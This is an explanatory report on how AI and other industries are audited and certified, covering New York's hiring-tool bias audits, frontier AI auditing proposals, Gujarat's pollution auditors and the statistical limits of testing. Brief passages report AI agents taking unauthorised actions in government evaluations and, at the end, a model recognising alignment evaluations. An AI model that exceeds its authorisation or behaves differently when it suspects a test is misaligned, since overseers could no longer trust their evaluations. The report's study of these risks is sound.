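For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

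### Who may carry out the audit

An auditor must be able to judge impartially and must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The auditor needs no accreditation. The rule sets no waiting period for former vendor employees who were not involved with the tool.

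Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some also advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified audits by others. Two thought that an auditor must not give advice, so they refused to call themselves auditors. They also found that advisory work paid better. For early audits, some employers had used another department of their own company, arguing that it was independent. The final rule excludes anyone who has an employment relationship with the employer during the audit, so these audits probably would not count.

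Getting data was a bigger practical problem. The law binds employers, but the vendor often holds the data, and some vendors refused to release it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party". One client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the law doesn't allow.

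Although New York specified the formula in detail, auditors have considerable freedom in choosing the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the law doesn't stop auditors from excluding certain periods, as long as they disclose this. The city also largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

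### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, a study of Local Law 144, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The study found no posted audit for 95% of employers, but it doesn't show how many of them broke the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the software has too little influence on its decisions to be covered. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure. Or it may be breaking the law, for example because it has never heard of it or wants to keep a bad result private. An outsider can't distinguish these cases. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that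 comply but not those that don't.

The published results looked good, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the study's 13 different audit reports above 0.8. That may mean that the tools are mostly fair, or that employers with worse results kept them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article by the consumer organisation that took part in the study, explains that publishing evidence of discrimination invites lawsuits, so an employer's lawyers may consider it safer not to comply. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. If one tool counts as one violation, the maximum for a full year is about $550,000, but the law doesn't specify what counts as a violation, and an employer pays nothing if nobody checks whether it complied.

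### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Eleven audit organisations produced the reports, and the three that produced the most, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for 56% of them. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

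The finding that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8 is consistent with the earlier study, because each audit reports many ratios. In the earlier study, 4% of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, which is about fifteen, or slightly more than one per report. Some low ratios will also arise by chance because so many of the groups are small. A single ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to look more closely at a tool, but it is weak evidence of discrimination on its own.

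Missing data is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. In the city's own example, the table on race alone gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84, but leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the software had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

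Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for an employer to claim that an audit has ruled out bias.

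Auditors didn't agree on the formula for the impact ratio. The rule requires them to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups qualified for comparison. The formula was the most precisely defined part of the audit, so the much vaguer terms in other laws will probably produce larger differences.

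About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows if there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit. In some of these, the applicants' scores were randomly generated by a computer, so the audit can't show how the tool treats real people. Most reports used data from real applications, but the rule lets auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. Readers of such a report can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it, or whether that employer's use of the tool is fair.

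Companies' descriptions of their audits give readers little hint of these findings. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

The law has had some benefits. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had made clients think about responsible AI and collect information about a system in one document. The law has also given researchers far more figures to scrutinise. But Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring.

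### Enforcement in New York

New York City relies mainly on complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people on its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, to report employers that have not had an audit, posted a summary or given notice. But a rejected applicant who sees no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because some complaints may never have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% did not get through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s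 AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not proven breaches, but the difference shows that two reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered technical help. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the Comptroller wanted the department to find out why people complain so rarely and to look for violations itself.

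The department accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department also has to deal with pricing and subscriptions, so more staff may not lead to more checks of bias audits. In May 2026 council members proposed a separate AI oversight office with its own complaints portal, Hoodline reported. Another measure, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, orders research on how such tools affect employees.

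Other states have drawn on New York's law without requiring an audit. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants what a tool is for and which data it uses. If someone sues for discrimination, a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. In Illinois, employers have been liable since January 2026 if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. These laws give employers a reason to find and correct bias, whereas New York's law mainly requires them to publish figures. Employers may be more willing to look for bad results if they test privately, but the public will see less of what they find.

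### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act gives auditors more power than New York does. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and requires them, among other things, to assess and reduce risks from recommendation algorithms. Under Article 37, as adopted in 2022, the company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor may not sell the company related non-audit services in the twelve months before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Groves and colleagues report that management consulting firms offer audits under this Act, but that none was auditing hiring tools in New York when they did their interviews.

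The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". New York's auditors don't have to do this, since their law has no pass mark. If the opinion is not positive, the company must explain within a month which recommendations it has carried out, or justify not doing so. It must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

An opinion is more useful to the public than a table of ratios, but it depends more on the auditor's judgement. The Digital Services Act requires measures against serious risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is as vague as the AI Act's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy. Suppose a video platform changes its algorithm and teenagers then see 20% fewer videos about extreme dieting. One auditor might find that effective and give a positive opinion, while another might want to know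 why the other 80% remain. Readers can only compare the two opinions if each report explains how its auditor decided what was enough.

### Access to leading AI developers

The AI Act does not require a certificate for general-purpose AI models, so outside assessment of the companies that build the most capable models has developed differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that allow more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published.

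Outside testing can still find serious problems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 cases, spread over ten of its evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Two leading developers published similar accounts of their own tests. These reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is at companies that published nothing.

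Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of all companies whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone outside uses it, and someone who steals the model could remove safeguards that worked well in every test.

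The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best that assessors achieve today. They depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information and less trust in what the company says, and it covers risks across the company. The paper wants the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
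- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** leave progressively less to trust. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every large model for dangerous abilities before its own staff use the model. An auditor at the lowest level might read the test reports for the models on the company's list, but this wouldn't reveal a model left off the list. An auditor with access to records of how the company used its computers could look for a large training run that matches none of the listed models. The auditor would still need a way to know that the records were complete, which is partly why the highest level is so difficult.

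A grade of this kind would have helped in New York, where the term "bias audit" can cover both a report based on random scores and one based on thousands of real applications. Investors and insurers could also use it to judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion. But companies would have to refrain from advertising the conclusion without the grade.

An audit of a frontier developer may also become outdated within days or weeks because the company changes its models and software so often. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically if they change. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture would get a thorough periodic review, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra one.

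Much of the rest of the proposal concerns auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. Auditors could choose their own tests and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. A non-profit body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would supervise them under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation.

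Developers worry about their trade secrets, so a few auditors might inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company won't show to anyone, though the auditors would have to trust the summary. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one.

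Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that would probably get some of the work it creates. Nobody has yet shown that auditors could do all this as fast as developers release models. The paper warns that audits could degenerate into a "checkbox exercise".

### Few countries require outside evaluation

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The study leaves out the United States and China, where most leading developers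 are, so it doesn't show what those companies must do at home.

A second comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, covers 24 countries. It found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report relies on public information and counts arrangements without testing whether they work. Its contributors include AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Even so, its main finding agrees with that of Schwab and colleagues, who used a different method and looked mostly at legal texts.

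Countries without their own rules might benefit from the EU's if developers use the same safeguards everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on this. One is that a company can sell the same model worldwide but give only its European customers the full documentation, because the documents cost little compared with the model. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a less safe version for other markets would cost more than it saved. If the first view is right, a customer in Kenya could be using a model that outsiders had examined in detail but be unable to read their findings.

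Some governments have set up their own bodies to evaluate models. According to Schwab and colleagues, almost none of the bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings. Such a body could find that a model helps people make a weapon and still be unable to order the developer to fix it.

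## What does certification in other industries show about its reliability?

It is hard to tell whether an AI auditor's report is accurate, because hardly anyone repeats the audit. Researchers have been better able to check auditors' accuracy in older industries. The strongest evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared auditors' pollution readings with independent ones and changed how the auditors were hired and paid.

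### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards much like those for AI certifiers. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar it for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

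The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a different system in 2009 and 2010:

| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Nobody; assignment is random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
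| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeat checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, such as dust and soot, were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made the plants look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

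Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The changed system reduced this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the changed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. It comes mostly from water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution, and it shrinks if the most extreme readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement was concentrated among the heaviest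 polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for those plants. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every plant in the changed system got random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks together. To test whether random assignment works alone, the researchers would have needed a group of plants with only that change, but 473 plants were too few to split into so many groups.

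The reward for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Auditors then reported much more pollution at plants in the changed system but not at the others. This suggests that the reward had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed then too.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the elements depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody checks could simply keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat checks would be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a government could succeed by copying only the cheapest element.

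Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to J-PAL, since 2015 software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that experts now recheck the auditors' work. India then introduced national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) that prescribe random assignment but leave fees to guidelines. Auditors' tasks under these rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), so it is unclear how far random assignment will extend. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

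### Privacy seals and selection effects

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for problems such as junk mail and spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

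The likely explanation is that the websites that sought the seal already differed from those that didn't (a selection effect), so this doesn't mean that the seal made them worse. A dubious website has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier checks little, many dubious websites will apply and get the seal. Economists call this adverse selection.

Edelman derives a simple condition for a useful certificate: trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

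P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

In these data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study in September 2006, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every applicant that passed had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve and still be worse than the average site without a seal. TRUSTe's record on complaints is harder to defend. According to Edelman, it had received 3,416 complaints since 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

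The study has weaknesses too. SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still deserve its seal. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The 5.4% applies only to members popular enough to be in the sample. Of the 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's full list in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, required more thorough checks. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the number is too small to rule out chance. The checks may have made the seal more reliable, but they also made it slow to obtain. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants, and few websites ever had the seal.

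### What factory auditors report

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands have private auditors inspect their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour and blocked emergency exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, but the number varied with who paid and who was on the team:

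| Circumstance | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |

Teams with more training in auditing also reported more violations, but a graduate degree made no significant difference.

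Selection is less of a problem here because Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so a factory's size or industry can't explain the differences. They also took into account how many audits a factory had already had, since later audits usually find fewer violations. But nobody counted the violations independently, the way the engineering colleges had measured pollution in Gujarat. The study therefore shows which auditors report more violations, and we can only infer that they are more accurate.

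An 8% difference, or about half a violation per audit, looks small compared with the false reports in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A supplier that pays for the audit but can't switch auditors has less influence over the auditor. The two studies measure different things, so this is only a hint that choosing the auditor may matter more than paying for the audit.

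An average difference can be small even when one of the cases behind it is a disastrous failure. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, hundreds of workers died there in a fire, some trapped behind emergency exits that had been locked in violation of the standard.

### ISO certificates on paper and in practice

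ISO/IEC 42001 most closely resembles ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Both standards are used to certify how an organisation is run, and they have existed long enough for researchers to study what happens after certification.

The results for ISO 9001 include benefits for the companies that adopt it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were much less likely to close. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings.

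The selection effect may run in the opposite direction here, since well-managed or ambitious companies are probably more likely to seek the certificate. Matching companies by traits such as size and industry removes some of these differences, but researchers can't easily match them by the quality of their managers. The benefits also went mainly to the companies and their employees. Injury rates declined slightly but the total cost of injuries did not, so generally better management did not bring a clear improvement in safety. Similarly, an AI company could grow faster after getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without its software becoming any fairer to job applicants.

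Research on ISO 14001 is less favourable. According to *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, certified firms do not always improve their environmental performance, often because they adopt the standard symbolically and keep it separate from their daily work. A factory might have a complete set of written environmental procedures while its staff run the machines as before. Firms that implement the standard thoroughly tend to do better, but both kinds of firm hold the same certificate. Auditors are more likely to tell them apart if they spend more time watching staff and less time reading procedures.

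### What carries over to AI

AI providers usually choose and pay their certifiers, as Gujarat's plants did, so the incentives are almost the same. Gujarat's auditors misreported on a large scale despite strict rules on paper, which suggests that rules on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest are not enough. Accredited AI certifiers are supervised more closely, since an accreditation body watches some of their audits. But auditors will probably be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching, whereas the engineering colleges' visits in Gujarat were a surprise.

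A large certifier with a valuable reputation may also behave better than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but point out that concentration has not kept reporting reliable in the United States.

The biggest difference is what a second assessor can check. In Gujarat, a college could take another sample from the same pipe, typically about ten days later, and compare the two numbers. Some AI tests, such as the stadium firm's test for false alerts, are even easier to repeat if the firm keeps the exact system version and the original images.

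Many other requirements have no such reading. The AI Act also requires effective human oversight and an acceptable level of remaining risk, and two honest assessors can disagree about both. City and state reviewers in New York disagreed widely even about the same published bias audits. Differences between a first and second assessment could therefore reflect honest disagreement as well as dishonesty. Paying certifiers more for agreeing with the second assessor, as Gujarat did, could encourage them to give the conventional answer instead of the one they think is right.

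Repeat checks are still useful if they concentrate on facts. A second assessor can check whether the stadium firm tested as many people as it reported, and whether the certifier's auditors interviewed the stewards. Where a requirement depends on judgement, several assessors could examine the same case independently and publish their reasons. This would show how much the result depends on the assessor, but it would cost much more than taking another water sample.

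### Redesigning the audit market

Pooled payment would work much the same way for AI, with providers paying a public body that pays the certifier a fixed fee whatever the result. Setting that fee would be difficult. About nine in ten plants in the Gujarat study made textiles, so a single price was reasonable, but an AI system that sorts photographs and one that identifies faces in a crowd need very different amounts of work to assess. Several price bands would help, but they would give providers a reason to describe their systems as simple. Assessments might also become more expensive. Money raised for the study covered the fixed fee, which was nearly twice the usual price, so the experiment did not test whether plants would willingly pay that much.

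Random assignment stops providers from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it requires enough certifiers with the right expertise. If only two notified bodies were qualified to assess remote biometric identification, the stadium firm would have an even chance of getting the one it would have chosen. Providers might also object to showing trade secrets to a certifier they did not choose, especially one that works for their competitors. Each new certifier would also have to learn how a complicated system works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time.

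Rotating auditors is a milder remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same audit firm did not prevent false reports, presumably because the next firm also wanted to please the plant. The factory study supports rotating individual auditors, since teams with a returning member reported fewer violations. But several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back saves time and money because they already know the site. An AI certifier could compromise by replacing one team member at each audit.

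The cost of repeat checks depends on how many certificates there are. Suppose an authority repeats a random 20% of assessments. A certifier that wrongly approves one system has an 80% chance of avoiding a check on it. If it wrongly approves ten, the chance that none is checked falls to about 11% (0.8^10). The threat of a repeat check is therefore weak for a certifier with few clients, as many AI certifiers will have at first, unless the authority checks a larger share. In Gujarat, the whole reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative. There is no comparable estimate for AI, where the harm that an honest assessment prevents is harder to price.

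Publishing reports costs less and lets outsiders look for patterns, such as a certifier that never finds a serious problem. Edelman proposes that certifiers also publish the complaints they receive about certified websites. But companies may withhold reports with bad results, as some employers in New York may have done. Published reports can also contain false readings. The auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to the regulator, which could not tell from the documents alone which readings were invented.

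Some rules for AI and algorithms already include parts of these remedies, such as New York's published summaries and the Digital Services Act's ten-year limit on auditors. The AI Act does not require anyone to repeat a random sample of assessments. It comes closest to the Gujarat model for the systems that the AI Office supervises, because the provider seems not to choose the notified body, although the provider still pays that body directly.

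## What can a certificate guarantee about safety and about rights?

A certificate supports the narrow claim that on a given date a named assessor found enough evidence that a defined object met defined requirements. Reforms like Gujarat's could make that claim more reliable, but not broader. For the stadium system, the claim might be that in March 2028 a notified body found enough evidence that version 3 met the AI Act's requirements. The club wants to know whether the software will work all season without getting innocent people stopped, and the certificate is useful but incomplete evidence of that. Some spectators will want to know whether the club should scan their faces at all, and the certificate hardly helps answer that question.

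### What clean tests can exclude

If an assessor tests a system 300 times and finds no failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can easily pass 300 tests. A system that fails with probability p each time will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The assessor can work out the failure rate at which such a clean result would be only 5% likely:

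(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, so 300 tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%.

| Clean tests | Failure rates they exclude | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 100,000 |
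| 300 | Above 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above one in a million | 1 |

A bound of 1% may be good enough for software that sorts holiday photographs, but not for software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

Tests often provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the 300 tests use ten photographs each of 30 people, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. If the firm divides 300 people among ten groups, it has only 30 tests per group, and the system could still fail nearly one in ten members of any group. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the firm repairs the fault and runs the same 300 tests again, a clean result is weak evidence because the developers have just worked on those cases, so the assessor needs new ones.

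A computer can compare three million photographs quickly, but the stadium firm would also need pictures of about that many people under stadium conditions. Engineers therefore often combine safeguards instead of testing directly for very rare failures. In the stadium, an innocent spectator is stopped only if the software raises a false alert and the steward wrongly confirms it. If each error happened at most once in a thousand times, and the errors were independent, both would happen together at most once in a million. About 3,000 error-free tests of each safeguard could support that figure, instead of three million tests of the whole system. But the errors aren't independent, because someone who closely resembles a banned fan may fool both the software and the steward. An assessor who accepts the calculation should therefore also test the software and steward together on lookalikes.

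### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will later handle. In practice, firms test with the data they can get, which may not be a random sample.

In an invented example, the stadium system wrongly flags 0.01% of spectators on dry days and 2% in heavy rain, when hoods and wet lenses obscure faces. An assessor who tests it on 10,000 people on dry days can expect one false alert. If it rains heavily at one match in twenty, the average rate over the season is 0.11%, eleven times the rate in the test. At a wet match with 40,000 spectators, the stewards would get about 800 false alerts instead of four. More tests on dry days would make the estimate of the dry-day rate more precise, but they wouldn't measure how the system performs in rain.

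Random sampling is an even worse guide when someone is trying to make the system fail. An applicant might discover that invisible text in a CV raises its score in the ranking software. A random sample of a million old CVs might contain no examples of this trick, but thousands of people could use it the day after the applicant posts it online. An assessor can hire people to attack the system, and a failed attack is some evidence of robustness, but it doesn't give a failure rate because nobody knows how the hired attackers compare with future ones.

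Use after sale can provide far more trials than testing does. Seventy-five matches with 40,000 spectators each give three million trials under real conditions. But the errors that stewards notice will mostly be false alerts, because they compare each flagged face with the photographs. They won't notice a banned person who walks in without an alert. Similarly, an employer won't notice good applicants whom the software ranks too low to interview. To measure such errors, the club could add volunteers' photographs to the list and send the volunteers through the gates, and the employer could interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

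### Updates, drift and substantial modification

Test results also describe only the version tested. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as the long-standing philosophical problem of when a thing that changes is still the same thing.

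Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects older people most, so the patients no longer resemble those in the development data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month on new hospital data. It also adds constraints to reduce differences by age, and explanations of what would have to change for a patient to get high priority. The hospital's own engineers also make changes, which the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

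The legal test treats these changes differently. The outbreak changes the patients, not the software. Engineers call this drift. The definition covers only changes to an AI system, so drift alone apparently can't trigger a new assessment, however much it worsens the results. The provider has to detect it through monitoring after sale. Retraining does change the system, but it doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned it in the original one. The new constraints and explanations trigger one only if they affect compliance or the intended purpose.

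The Act is also slightly inconsistent about how certain a change's effect on compliance must be to require a new assessment. Under the definition, the change must affect compliance, but the preamble refers to a change "which may affect" it. A provider could retrain its model, run its own tests, conclude that compliance was unaffected and skip the new assessment. Under the preamble's wording, a serious possibility of an effect might have been enough to require one. The preamble guides interpretation but isn't binding, so a notified body that prefers the stricter reading may have to argue for it.

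If the hospital's engineers made a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of its own version. In 2026, the European Union clarified what the original provider must then give the new one, including sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. That should help the hospital carry out a new assessment, though it may not have realised that a few changes had made it a provider.

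Ferrario proposes a stricter test. A system remains the same only if it keeps its purpose, its set of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the degree to which it meets them. By this test, the hospital's software has probably become a new system, unless the provider planned the changes. Providers would have to state in advance how much deterioration they will tolerate. But the test uses a function to combine all the commitments into one overall level, and somebody has to choose the weights. A stable overall level could hide worse results for older patients. Ferrario offers the test as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tried it as a compliance procedure.

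The Act also has no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same, which matters for anyone relying on a certificate. In Ferrario's example, a provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If one reports a dangerous fault, an authority must decide whether the other eleven need to act, even though their copies may have changed in different ways. The same question arises when a reseller markets the software under another name. The medical devices law lets manufacturers reuse clinical data from an equivalent device if they can show technical, biological and clinical similarity, but Ferrario finds no comparable rule for AI systems that are not part of a regulated product.

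A certificate could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software's files, which would let a buyer check whether two copies are identical. Even a trivial update would change the hash, so the buyer would still need a record of what had changed. Ferrario hoped that the Commission's template for monitoring plans would bring more precise measurements, but providers will not have to use it.

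### Models that recognise a test

Statistical bounds from tests are also of little use if a system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions when the software detected laboratory conditions. A large language model can learn from its training to recognise signs of a test, so it may behave differently during one without anyone programming it to.

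*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. It could have considered this without changing its behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that 96% of the results were misleading.

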